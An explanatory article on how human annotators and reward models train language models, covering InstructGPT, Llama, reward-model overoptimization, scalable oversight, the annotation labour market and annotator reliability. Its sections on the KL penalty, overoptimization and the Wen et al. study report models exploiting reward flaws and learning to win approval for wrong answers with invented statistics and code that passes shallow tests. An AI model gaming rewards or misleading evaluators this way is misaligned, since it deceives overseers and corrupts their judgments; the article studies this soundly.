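# Overseeing very large language models: the limits of human annotators, automated preference learning and pluralism

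## What do human annotators do in training a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge but does not make it good at answering people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, produces George W. Bush's name and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

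Much of that further training relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers hire people, usually called annotators, to pick the best of several answers, and then train the model to give the kind of answer the annotators picked. The method depends on annotators being able to understand the answers and keep up with the volume. Both become harder as models write more and produce work that is more difficult to check, and developers have started to hand part of the judging to AI systems.

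### InstructGPT

The standard historical case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. It kept the group small so that researchers could stay in close contact with the annotators and settle edge cases in a shared chat room.

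The work went in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers themselves, for about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever a user types in). OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, models wrote between four and nine candidate responses each, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
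3. The model from the first stage wrote fresh answers to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The model under training at this point is the policy.

No annotator supplied a label in the third stage.

In the ranking stage, a contractor saw the prompt and one answer at a time, rated each answer from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice. The contractor then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. Written guidance defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and explained how to trade them off. OpenAI changed this guidance along the way, telling contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when it collected the reward model's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished policy.

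*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes an additional step between ranking and the reward model. If several annotators judge the same answers, somebody has to decide how to combine their verdicts, for example by majority vote. OpenAI mostly skipped this step because, to limit costs, it had only one contractor label most comparisons. Its reward model still combined the contractors' judgments by fitting one score to the choices of 40 people who often disagreed.

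### From rankings to scores

A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI's 33,000 rankings therefore came to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million preference comparisons, less the ties, which it dropped. Each comparison records only that one answer beat another. To get from there to a score, one needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

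P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores 2.5 and answer B 1.5. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Training infers the scores from the annotators' choices. The algorithm adjusts the reward model until the model gives those choices a high probability. For each pair, the penalty is −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)). When A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and about 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so surprising choices move the scores more. The penalty depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. OpenAI set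 the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The formula assumes that each answer has one score for everybody, just as a chess player has one rating. The reward model therefore can't distinguish a 73–27 split in which every annotator wavers from one in which a firm minority prefers B. The formula also implies that people almost never pick the worse option when the gap between scores is large. Real people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of responses were random.

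OpenAI's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the judgments of four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the unseen contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, which is close to the rate at which contractors agreed with one another. For contractors whose judgments were in the training data, the figure was 72.4%. This is some evidence that the reward models had learned more than individual quirks, although the unseen contractors had passed the same screening as everyone else.

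### Training the policy

The policy does not simply chase the highest score. The usual objective is to maximize

expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The starting model is the one from the first stage, which imitates the contractors' written answers. The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from it. For each answer the policy writes, we divide the probability the policy gives it by the probability the starting model gives it, then take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many answers, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

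β is the price of moving. OpenAI set it at 0.02, which means that one point of reward pays for a log-ratio of 50. That sounds like a lot, since the answer has become e^50 times more likely, but the ratio builds up over the whole text. In an answer of 100 tokens (the word-pieces in which models write) it amounts to making each token about 1.65 times more likely than before. With a higher β the policy stays close to where it started and gains little reward. With β at zero it can go wherever the scores lead.

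Following the scores everywhere is risky because the reward model has learned from a sample. Its scores for answers unlike those the annotators saw are guesses, and some will be too high. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, and it will find the mistaken ones along with the deserved ones. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" for this reason. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives the two standard reasons for the KL penalty: preventing reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward, and preserving the model's command of language.

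OpenAI's experiments support the second reason only in part. After reinforcement learning, its models did worse on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team raised β to as much as a hundred times its normal value on the smallest model, but the model still did worse on those tests and its reward fell sharply. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into this training worked much better, and OpenAI trained the final InstructGPT models this way.

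The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Other contractors, who had produced no training data, showed similar preferences.

Annotators see only a model's text, not its parameters, so ranking a short email from a huge model is no harder than ranking the same email from a small one. Judging gets harder when the answers are longer, more technical or more numerous, as they tend to be with large models. OpenAI's reward model did not need to be as large as the language model either. It had 6 billion parameters and was used to train language models with up to 175 billion. OpenAI also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, but found that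 their training was less stable and that they required much more computation.

### The reward model as automation

In RLHF, people judge a sample of answers, and a reward model is trained on their judgments. The reward model then scores answers that nobody has read, and these scores are used to train the policy. RLHF therefore relies on automated scoring, as methods that use AI judges do.

In a single InstructGPT training run, the reward model scored about as many answers as the contractors had ranked, which is a little surprising. Each policy trained on 256,000 scored answers, and the contractors had ranked somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000, at four to nine answers per prompt.

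The savings came from using the same reward model for every policy OpenAI trained, in three sizes and two variants. Together these policies needed about 1.5 million scored answers, not counting experiments. A reward model can keep scoring for as long as there is computing power to run it. Timing probably mattered as much. Each run took about 500 rounds of 512 answers, and the policy was updated after every round before it produced the next answers. Human annotators would have had to judge 512 new answers and then wait for the update, about 500 times per run.

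The aim from the start was to automate human feedback. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games, and asked contractors which of two video clips, each a second or two long, showed better behavior. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so using human feedback directly as the reward would have been "prohibitively expensive". With a reward learned from these comparisons, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most tasks.

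Direct Preference Optimization, a later method that Coyne discusses as an increasingly popular relative of RLHF, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. People still judge a sample, and the policy itself generalizes from their judgments. RLHF has also become one part of a larger process. In the September 2026 edition, Lambert places it alongside imitation of written answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Preference training is mostly used for style and other qualities that are hard to define, for which no such program exists.

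### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behavior from a machine when people can evaluate it properly but don't have time to do so often, so a small amount of human judgment has to guide a large amount of behavior. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but put aside a stray cellphone. It could reliably tell rubbish from property by asking the people in the office, but they would not put up with being asked every time. More generally, the designer would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That is too long to spend on each training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor,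 which can be wrong.

One remedy that Amodei and colleagues list in their 2016 paper is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the real evaluation is missing. RLHF does this with its reward model, so it already counts as a form of scalable oversight by the paper's definition. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 work on video clips.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) later applied the term to a harder problem, supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The user in the robot example could judge the office well if given time, but more time may not help people supervise these systems. In RLHF, a reward model only makes up for a shortage of annotators' time. If annotators cannot tell a correct proof from one that only looks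 correct, the reward model will learn to reward proofs that look correct, and will do so at scale.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, uses "scalable oversight" to cover both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behavior. In this sense, the term could be defined as methods for supervising an AI system on work that unaided people cannot check well enough or fast enough. Some claims about scalable oversight concern only one of these problems. For instance, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. That finding must be about protocols for evaluating complex behavior rather than about reward models, because OpenAI's customers were using InstructGPT, which was trained with a reward model, years earlier.

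Oversight of a model's answers can follow one of three arrangements:

- **People judge.** Annotators read the candidate responses and choose, as they did for InstructGPT. A reward model may then extend their choices.
- **People judge with AI help.** A person still makes the choice, but an AI system supplies criticism, evidence or arguments. Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult exam questions while chatting with an assistant that was often wrong, and left it to them to decide what to believe. In debate, another proposal of this kind, a model argues for and against an answer and a human picks the winner.
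- **AI judges under human instructions.** People write down what a good answer is, and a language model does the comparing. The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, from the AI company Anthropic, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits with showing that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgment.

These three arrangements overlap. OpenAI's contractors also worked from written instructions, and a developer can train a reward model on an AI judge's choices just as well as on a contractor's. Using an AI judge differs from the other two arrangements in that no person has to read both answers to compare them.

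## Does the supply of human labels run out as models grow?

A language model's parameter count is distinct from the number of answers that need a score, the time and expertise each answer takes, and how often labels become outdated because the policy has changed. People often conflate these four quantities when they argue for AI judges on the grounds that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs more labels than annotators have time to supply.

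Parameter count has no direct effect on an annotator's work. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the 70 billion in its largest Llama 2 model. But the average answer annotators read for Meta's preference data grew by about a fifth, from 234 tokens to 284, according to the company's papers *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The number of answers to score depends on how many prompts the developer uses, how many answers the policy writes to each, and how many rounds the training lasts. A developer can train a small model with ten million scored answers or a large one with ten thousand.

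The time and expertise needed to label an output depend on the task. Larger models tend to be better at harder work, so people give them more of it, and labeling their outputs often takes more time and expertise as a result. How stale the labels become depends on how far the policy moves during training, and a small policy can also move a long way.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a policy on 8 million answers, in 1,000 rounds of 8,000. That is about five times as many answers as all of OpenAI's InstructGPT policies needed combined. Scoring every answer by hand, at 3 minutes each, would take 400,000 hours, or about 220 years of full-time work for one person at about 1,800 hours a year.

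Now suppose the answers come from long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or code editor, and each answer takes 2 hours to check. Checking all 8 million would take 16 million hours. The developer could instead collect 100,000 human comparisons, train a reward model on them and use it to score the 8 million answers.

| What people judge | Time each | Hours | Person-years |
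|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million short answers | 3 minutes | 400,000 | 220 |
| 8 million long agent tasks | 2 hours | 16 million | 8,900 |
| 100,000 comparisons of short answers | 3 minutes | 5,000 | 3 |
| 100,000 comparisons of long agent tasks | 2 hours | 200,000 | 110 |

This calculation does not include the number of parameters. Moving from short answers to long tasks multiplies the work by 40, and using a reward model divides it by 80.

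Hiring more people doesn't remove the wait between rounds. Even with 8,000 annotators on call, one for each answer, scoring short answers would add 3 minutes per round, or 50 hours in all. Scoring the long tasks would add 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks of judging around the clock.

The 5,000 hours for a reward model seem very few by comparison, but that figure assumes the same 100,000 comparisons stay useful throughout training.

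### Stale labels in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta needed new human labels as its Llama 2 chat models improved. Training moved the models' answers away from the ones the reward model had learned from, and a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar answers. Meta therefore collected human comparisons in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning it gathered fresh ones on answers from the latest models.

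Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons over 14 batches, or about 100,000 a week. If we again assume 3 minutes per comparison, that took about 5,000 hours a week, or some 130 full-time annotators. The total is about 71,000 hours, or 39 person-years. Because the labels went stale, Meta had to do a modest job 14 times, which a large company could still afford.

Annotators also rated how much better the chosen answer was, and as the models improved, later batches held a larger share of pairs in which they saw hardly any difference. Such pairs are harder to learn from. Meta's reward model for safety picked the same answer as the annotator 94% of the time when the annotator had called it "significantly better", but only 55% of the time, little better than chance, when the difference was negligible. Each comparison therefore becomes less informative on average as the language model improves, even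 if the annotators are as careful as before.

Human-written answers lost their value sooner than human comparisons of answers did. Meta stopped collecting written answers after 27,540, partly because its model's own answers were often competitive with them, and moved the effort into collecting comparisons.

Meta has published less about the quantity of human labels used for Llama 3. The model card released with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions in April 2024 mentions "over 10M human-annotated examples". That number includes fine-tuning examples of all kinds, so it can't be compared with Llama 2's figure of 1.4 million, which counts only comparisons. The later paper gives the share of comparisons of each type (82% general English, 7% coding, 5% languages other than English, 6% reasoning and tools) but not the total. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document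 this kind of training, also finds only general statements about the quantity.

The paper describes how Meta dealt with preference labels going stale. Meta trained the model in six rounds and collected new annotations in each. The reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far, but Meta trained the policy mainly on the most recent batches, using Direct Preference Optimization. Meta also threw away comparisons in which the annotator had only a slight preference, so it paid for more labels than it used.

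Most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data came from models. For each prompt from an annotator, the latest policy typically generated between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model was used to select the best one for the next model to imitate. Meta could have bought more human labels, and it acknowledged that intensive annotation could in theory have fixed the problems it saw in programming. It instead generated more than 2.7 million synthetic programming examples, because they cost less, came in larger numbers and did not depend on the annotators' expertise. By Llama 3.1, Meta was using synthetic data for "the vast majority" of the examples its models learned to imitate.

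### How many comparisons does a reward model need?

If larger policies were better at exploiting a reward model's mistakes, developers would need more human labels as policies grew. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held back for testing. They trained smaller reward models on the rest, optimized answers against those models, and scored the results with the gold model.

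One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favorite. The gold score then follows a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce the gains. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score climbs to 2.5 at d = 5, then falls back to zero at d = 10. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout. The researchers call this overoptimization. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different formula with the same rise and fall.

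More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score. Larger reward models seem to learn more from each label. They generally improved faster as the data grew, and Meta found with Llama 2 that larger reward models were more accurate for the same amount of data.

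Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher level and gained less from optimization. They had expected it to overoptimize much faster, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy, and the gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that label demand rises with parameter count, because it covers only two policies, both very small by present standards. Another limitation is that the gold model, unlike people, labels difficult answers as quickly and consistently as easy ones.

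A newer study puts a number on the value of extra comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is small, the policy doesn't move far enough to use what the labels could teach it, and more labels won't help. If K is larger than about log M, the policy has exhausted the information in the labels, and pushing it further risks overoptimization. A developer with more comparisons can therefore afford to let the policy move further, but only a little further for each doubling. The size of the policy is not in the formula.

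They tested the data half of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted closely, even when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well in some of the tests, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. If the curve continued beyond the tested range, a developer would need about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat the gain made between 600 and 300,000. Going from 300,000 to 3 million would yield about 30% of that gain.

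At that logarithmic rate, more labels of the same kind stop being worth buying long before annotators run out of time to produce them. Meta found that Llama 2's reward models were still improving after 1.4 million comparisons, which is consistent with this because a logarithm never stops rising.

These experiments used no human labels, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Their theory also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. Each of Meta's weekly batches instead targeted the latest policy's outputs, and such fresh labels may be worth much more than the formula implies.

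### The market for expert annotators

Besides general annotators like those who worked on InstructGPT, developers now hire doctors, lawyers, engineers and mathematicians, often through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report from February 2026, Gold cites an estimate by an analyst at the research firm PitchBook that the industry is worth at least $17 billion. It isn't clear whether that means yearly revenue or the value of the companies.

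Figures for Mercor are more specific, though most come from the company itself. It hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. By September 2026 its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed a network of more than 100,000 experts, according to Dagens PS's Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Daily payments to experts grew from more than $1 million in February to more than $4 million. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year before, according to a financial document seen by The Information and summarized in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and about two thirds of it went to the contractors.

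Individual projects have also grown. A single OpenAI project can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained (*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026).

Pay varies widely. Mercor pays an average of $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general, according to figures the company compiled from job sites. Mint found Mercor offering up to $250 an hour to dermatologists, $150 to poets and $45 to a video editor. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. These are mostly advertised rates, and some workers get far less. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report that one company promised at least 26 euros an hour for labeling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as 3 euros.

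### In what sense are labels scarce?

Developers keep buying more human annotation, which suggests that it is still feasible. At $111 an hour, Mercor's payments alone would cover about 36,000 hours of expert work a day. Scoring 8 million short answers by hand would take 400,000 hours, or about 11 days of work at that rate. This would be possible, but a poor use of money when a reward model needs only 5,000 hours.

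Human labels are harder to supply for long tasks. Scoring 8 million long tasks by hand would occupy Mercor's whole paid workforce for about 15 months and cost $1.8 billion in wages. Fitting a reward model to 100,000 two-hour comparisons would cost about $22 million in wages, which is affordable. If the labels become outdated as fast as Llama 2's did and the developer replaces them 14 times over, wages would rise to about $310 million and the work would occupy Mercor's whole paid workforce for 11 weeks. These figures are for one model at one developer, and several developers are hiring from the same professions at once.

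Foody says demand from AI companies is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so, and such a shortage depends on the price. Higher rates will draw in more lawyers, up to a point, but they won't quickly produce more people who can check advanced mathematics.

Developers may also end up paying more for human expertise while having people read a smaller fraction of what their models write. Much of the work experts now sell is something other than comparing answers. Gold describes how Mercor's experts agree on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, before they grade a model's responses. A rubric can be reused, so an hour spent writing one may affect the scores of far more answers than an hour spent comparing two answers. Some researchers expect simulated software environments, where a model learns by completing tasks, to replace human feedback in certain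 areas. In July 2026, Mercor bought a company that builds these environments.

Even so, the experts' job gets harder as models improve. In the essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe, who trains language models, relays a friend's account of labeling mathematics for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. The friend wrote problems and corrected the model's reasoning at the first wrong step, usually up to three or four times before it reached the answer properly. If the model solved a problem quickly, the problem counted as too easy and he earned nothing, so an hour's work could yield no usable label. This is a secondhand account of one worker's experience, but Dagens PS reports a similar experience from Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI. He writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years,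 enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT, and gets the answer in half an hour.

There is therefore no serious shortage of ordinary comparisons of short answers. Developers can buy hundreds of thousands of them for less than they spend on many other parts of training, and extra ones soon add little. What is scarce is expert judgment of long or difficult work, made on answers from the current policy and delivered before training has moved on. Demand for these judgments grows as models become more capable, and it also depends on how developers train them. It would grow just as much if smaller models had the same abilities.

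## How reliable are annotators' judgments of a capable model's answers?

Labels can be poor even when a developer can afford plenty of them. An annotator may overlook a mistake, state a preference they would reverse a few days later, or paste the task into a chatbot. Careful annotators may also disagree because they want different things from an answer. Training a reward model on majority votes treats this disagreement as error, although it isn't.

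### Mistakes that annotators miss

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at winning approval for wrong answers. They trained two kinds of model, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, picking one of two options and arguing for it. The other wrote programs to solve algorithm problems.

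Human evaluators then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 people from Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts. The table gives the results before and after RLHF; the middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

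| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted | Share of all verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their errors harder to spot. The reading model produced made-up statistics that sounded authoritative, and its answers contained fewer contradictions. The programming model produced tangled code that still passed the few tests evaluators thought to run. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance.

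Evaluators also tended to be wrong about the same programs. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If they had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two evaluators would have been about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). A second evaluator would therefore often have repeated the first one's mistake.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious flaws in how Wen and colleagues trained the reading model. The training code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, and in 86–88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer, so the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a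 newer base model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. However, they repeated only the version with general chat preferences and did not repeat the human evaluation.

In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team replied that many companies cut off long texts in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated annotators with no time to check it. But the evaluators in their study did have the passage, even if three minutes was too short to read it all, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The truncation casts less doubt on the programming result. It affected about a third of the problems there, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the effect.

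The study is therefore weak evidence about how strongly ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but better evidence about evaluators. Even before RLHF, evaluators with the passage in front of them accepted more than 40% of the wrong reading answers, and flaws in the training code can't explain why they missed those errors. People could find the right answers when they had longer, since the answers treated as correct in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

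Later evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged AI answers to problems about logic circuits, and 68% of their judgments called a wrong answer correct. The students had to say which model was right, and on most questions none was, so the format probably raised the figure. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. The evaluators also reported being overwhelmed by the task, which may have increased this reliance.

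### Preferences that change

An annotator's preference may be unstable even when an answer contains no errors. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a technique from psychology. In the original "choice blindness" experiments, people chose between two faces, the experimenters secretly swapped them, and people failed to notice in 87% of cases.

Wu recruited 50 workers through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the choices, a page displayed the chosen answer and asked the worker to justify picking it. Four times per worker, the page displayed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Workers objected in only 18 of these 200 cases. One worker chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other answer,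 which called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

The swap came after the worker had chosen, so it could not have changed the original label. About a third of the justifications fitted the worker's real choice better than the answer on the screen, which suggests that some workers remembered more than they reported. The experiment is good evidence that a written justification doesn't prove much about why someone chose an answer, but it does not show that the worker would choose differently if asked again. For the labels themselves, it is more worrying that Wu's workers agreed with the dataset's original annotators only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

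*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again. They favored the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

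If each person has a settled preference and a fixed chance of choosing the wrong answer, 68% agreement between two sessions implies a 20% chance of error each time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and taste may matter more for personalized answers than for most others. But the gap between strong and slight preferences fits Meta's experience with Llama 2, whose reward model predicted slight preferences poorly.

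Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that annotators always have a settled preference to report. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from research on opinion polls. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when pollsters repeated a question months later. These people apparently had no opinion and answered only because someone asked.

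In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including one annotator's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello". They classified another 14 as preferences that the annotator had constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistent scores, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

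In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests differed only in wording, the same annotator's ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators raised the average harm rating and changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better, because an annotator who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful will look consistent even without reading carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering improves reward models.

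Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, since some remains among annotators who pass attention checks. They accept that annotators probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they expect unstable preferences mainly on questions about values. Repeating questions also doesn't reveal when annotators interpret the instructions differently, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both answer consistently.

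Unstable labels can damage a reward model in ways that are hard to detect with the usual tests. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers. For a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took about 33%. Reversals did far more harm when Wu concentrated them in close pairs, where people are also most likely to change their minds.

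### Labels that somebody else made

Some labels do not record the hired annotator's judgment in the first place. Cox reported in September 2026 that contractors working on OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do the work. His evidence comes from sources of different strength:

- **An internal document** forbids reviewers, who check other contractors' work, to use AI themselves. It also bans AI-detection tools as unreliable and tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because contractors would learn what to hide.
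- **Mercor's statement, on the record**, confirms that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. The company says it removes experts immediately when it confirms that they have done so. The statement gives no numbers.
- **Anonymous contractors** supplied the rest. Two said that people had lost their work over AI use, and one claimed that it happened "all the time". One admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

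The rules and the removals are fairly well established, but nobody has published a figure for how much AI-written work gets through. When it gets through, the developer is relying on an AI judge that it did not choose and has not tested. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work, but only speed would help them catch AI use by a contractor who submits just a choice between two answers.

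Another anonymous contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes chose the worst one on purpose, to sabotage training. This is only one person's account. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

Annotators who deliberately choose the worse answer do twice as much harm as those who choose at random. If 10% of annotators choose at random, the better answers' lead in the votes shrinks by 10%, but it shrinks by 20% if they deliberately choose the worse answer, because each of their votes also cancels an honest one. Other annotators can outvote a saboteur only if they label the same comparisons, and OpenAI had most of InstructGPT's comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

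### Why careful annotators disagree

Dataset publishers often release only a combined verdict for each pair of answers. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

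The researchers read samples of these pairs to work out the causes. One pair could have several, and the most common were these:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
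| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

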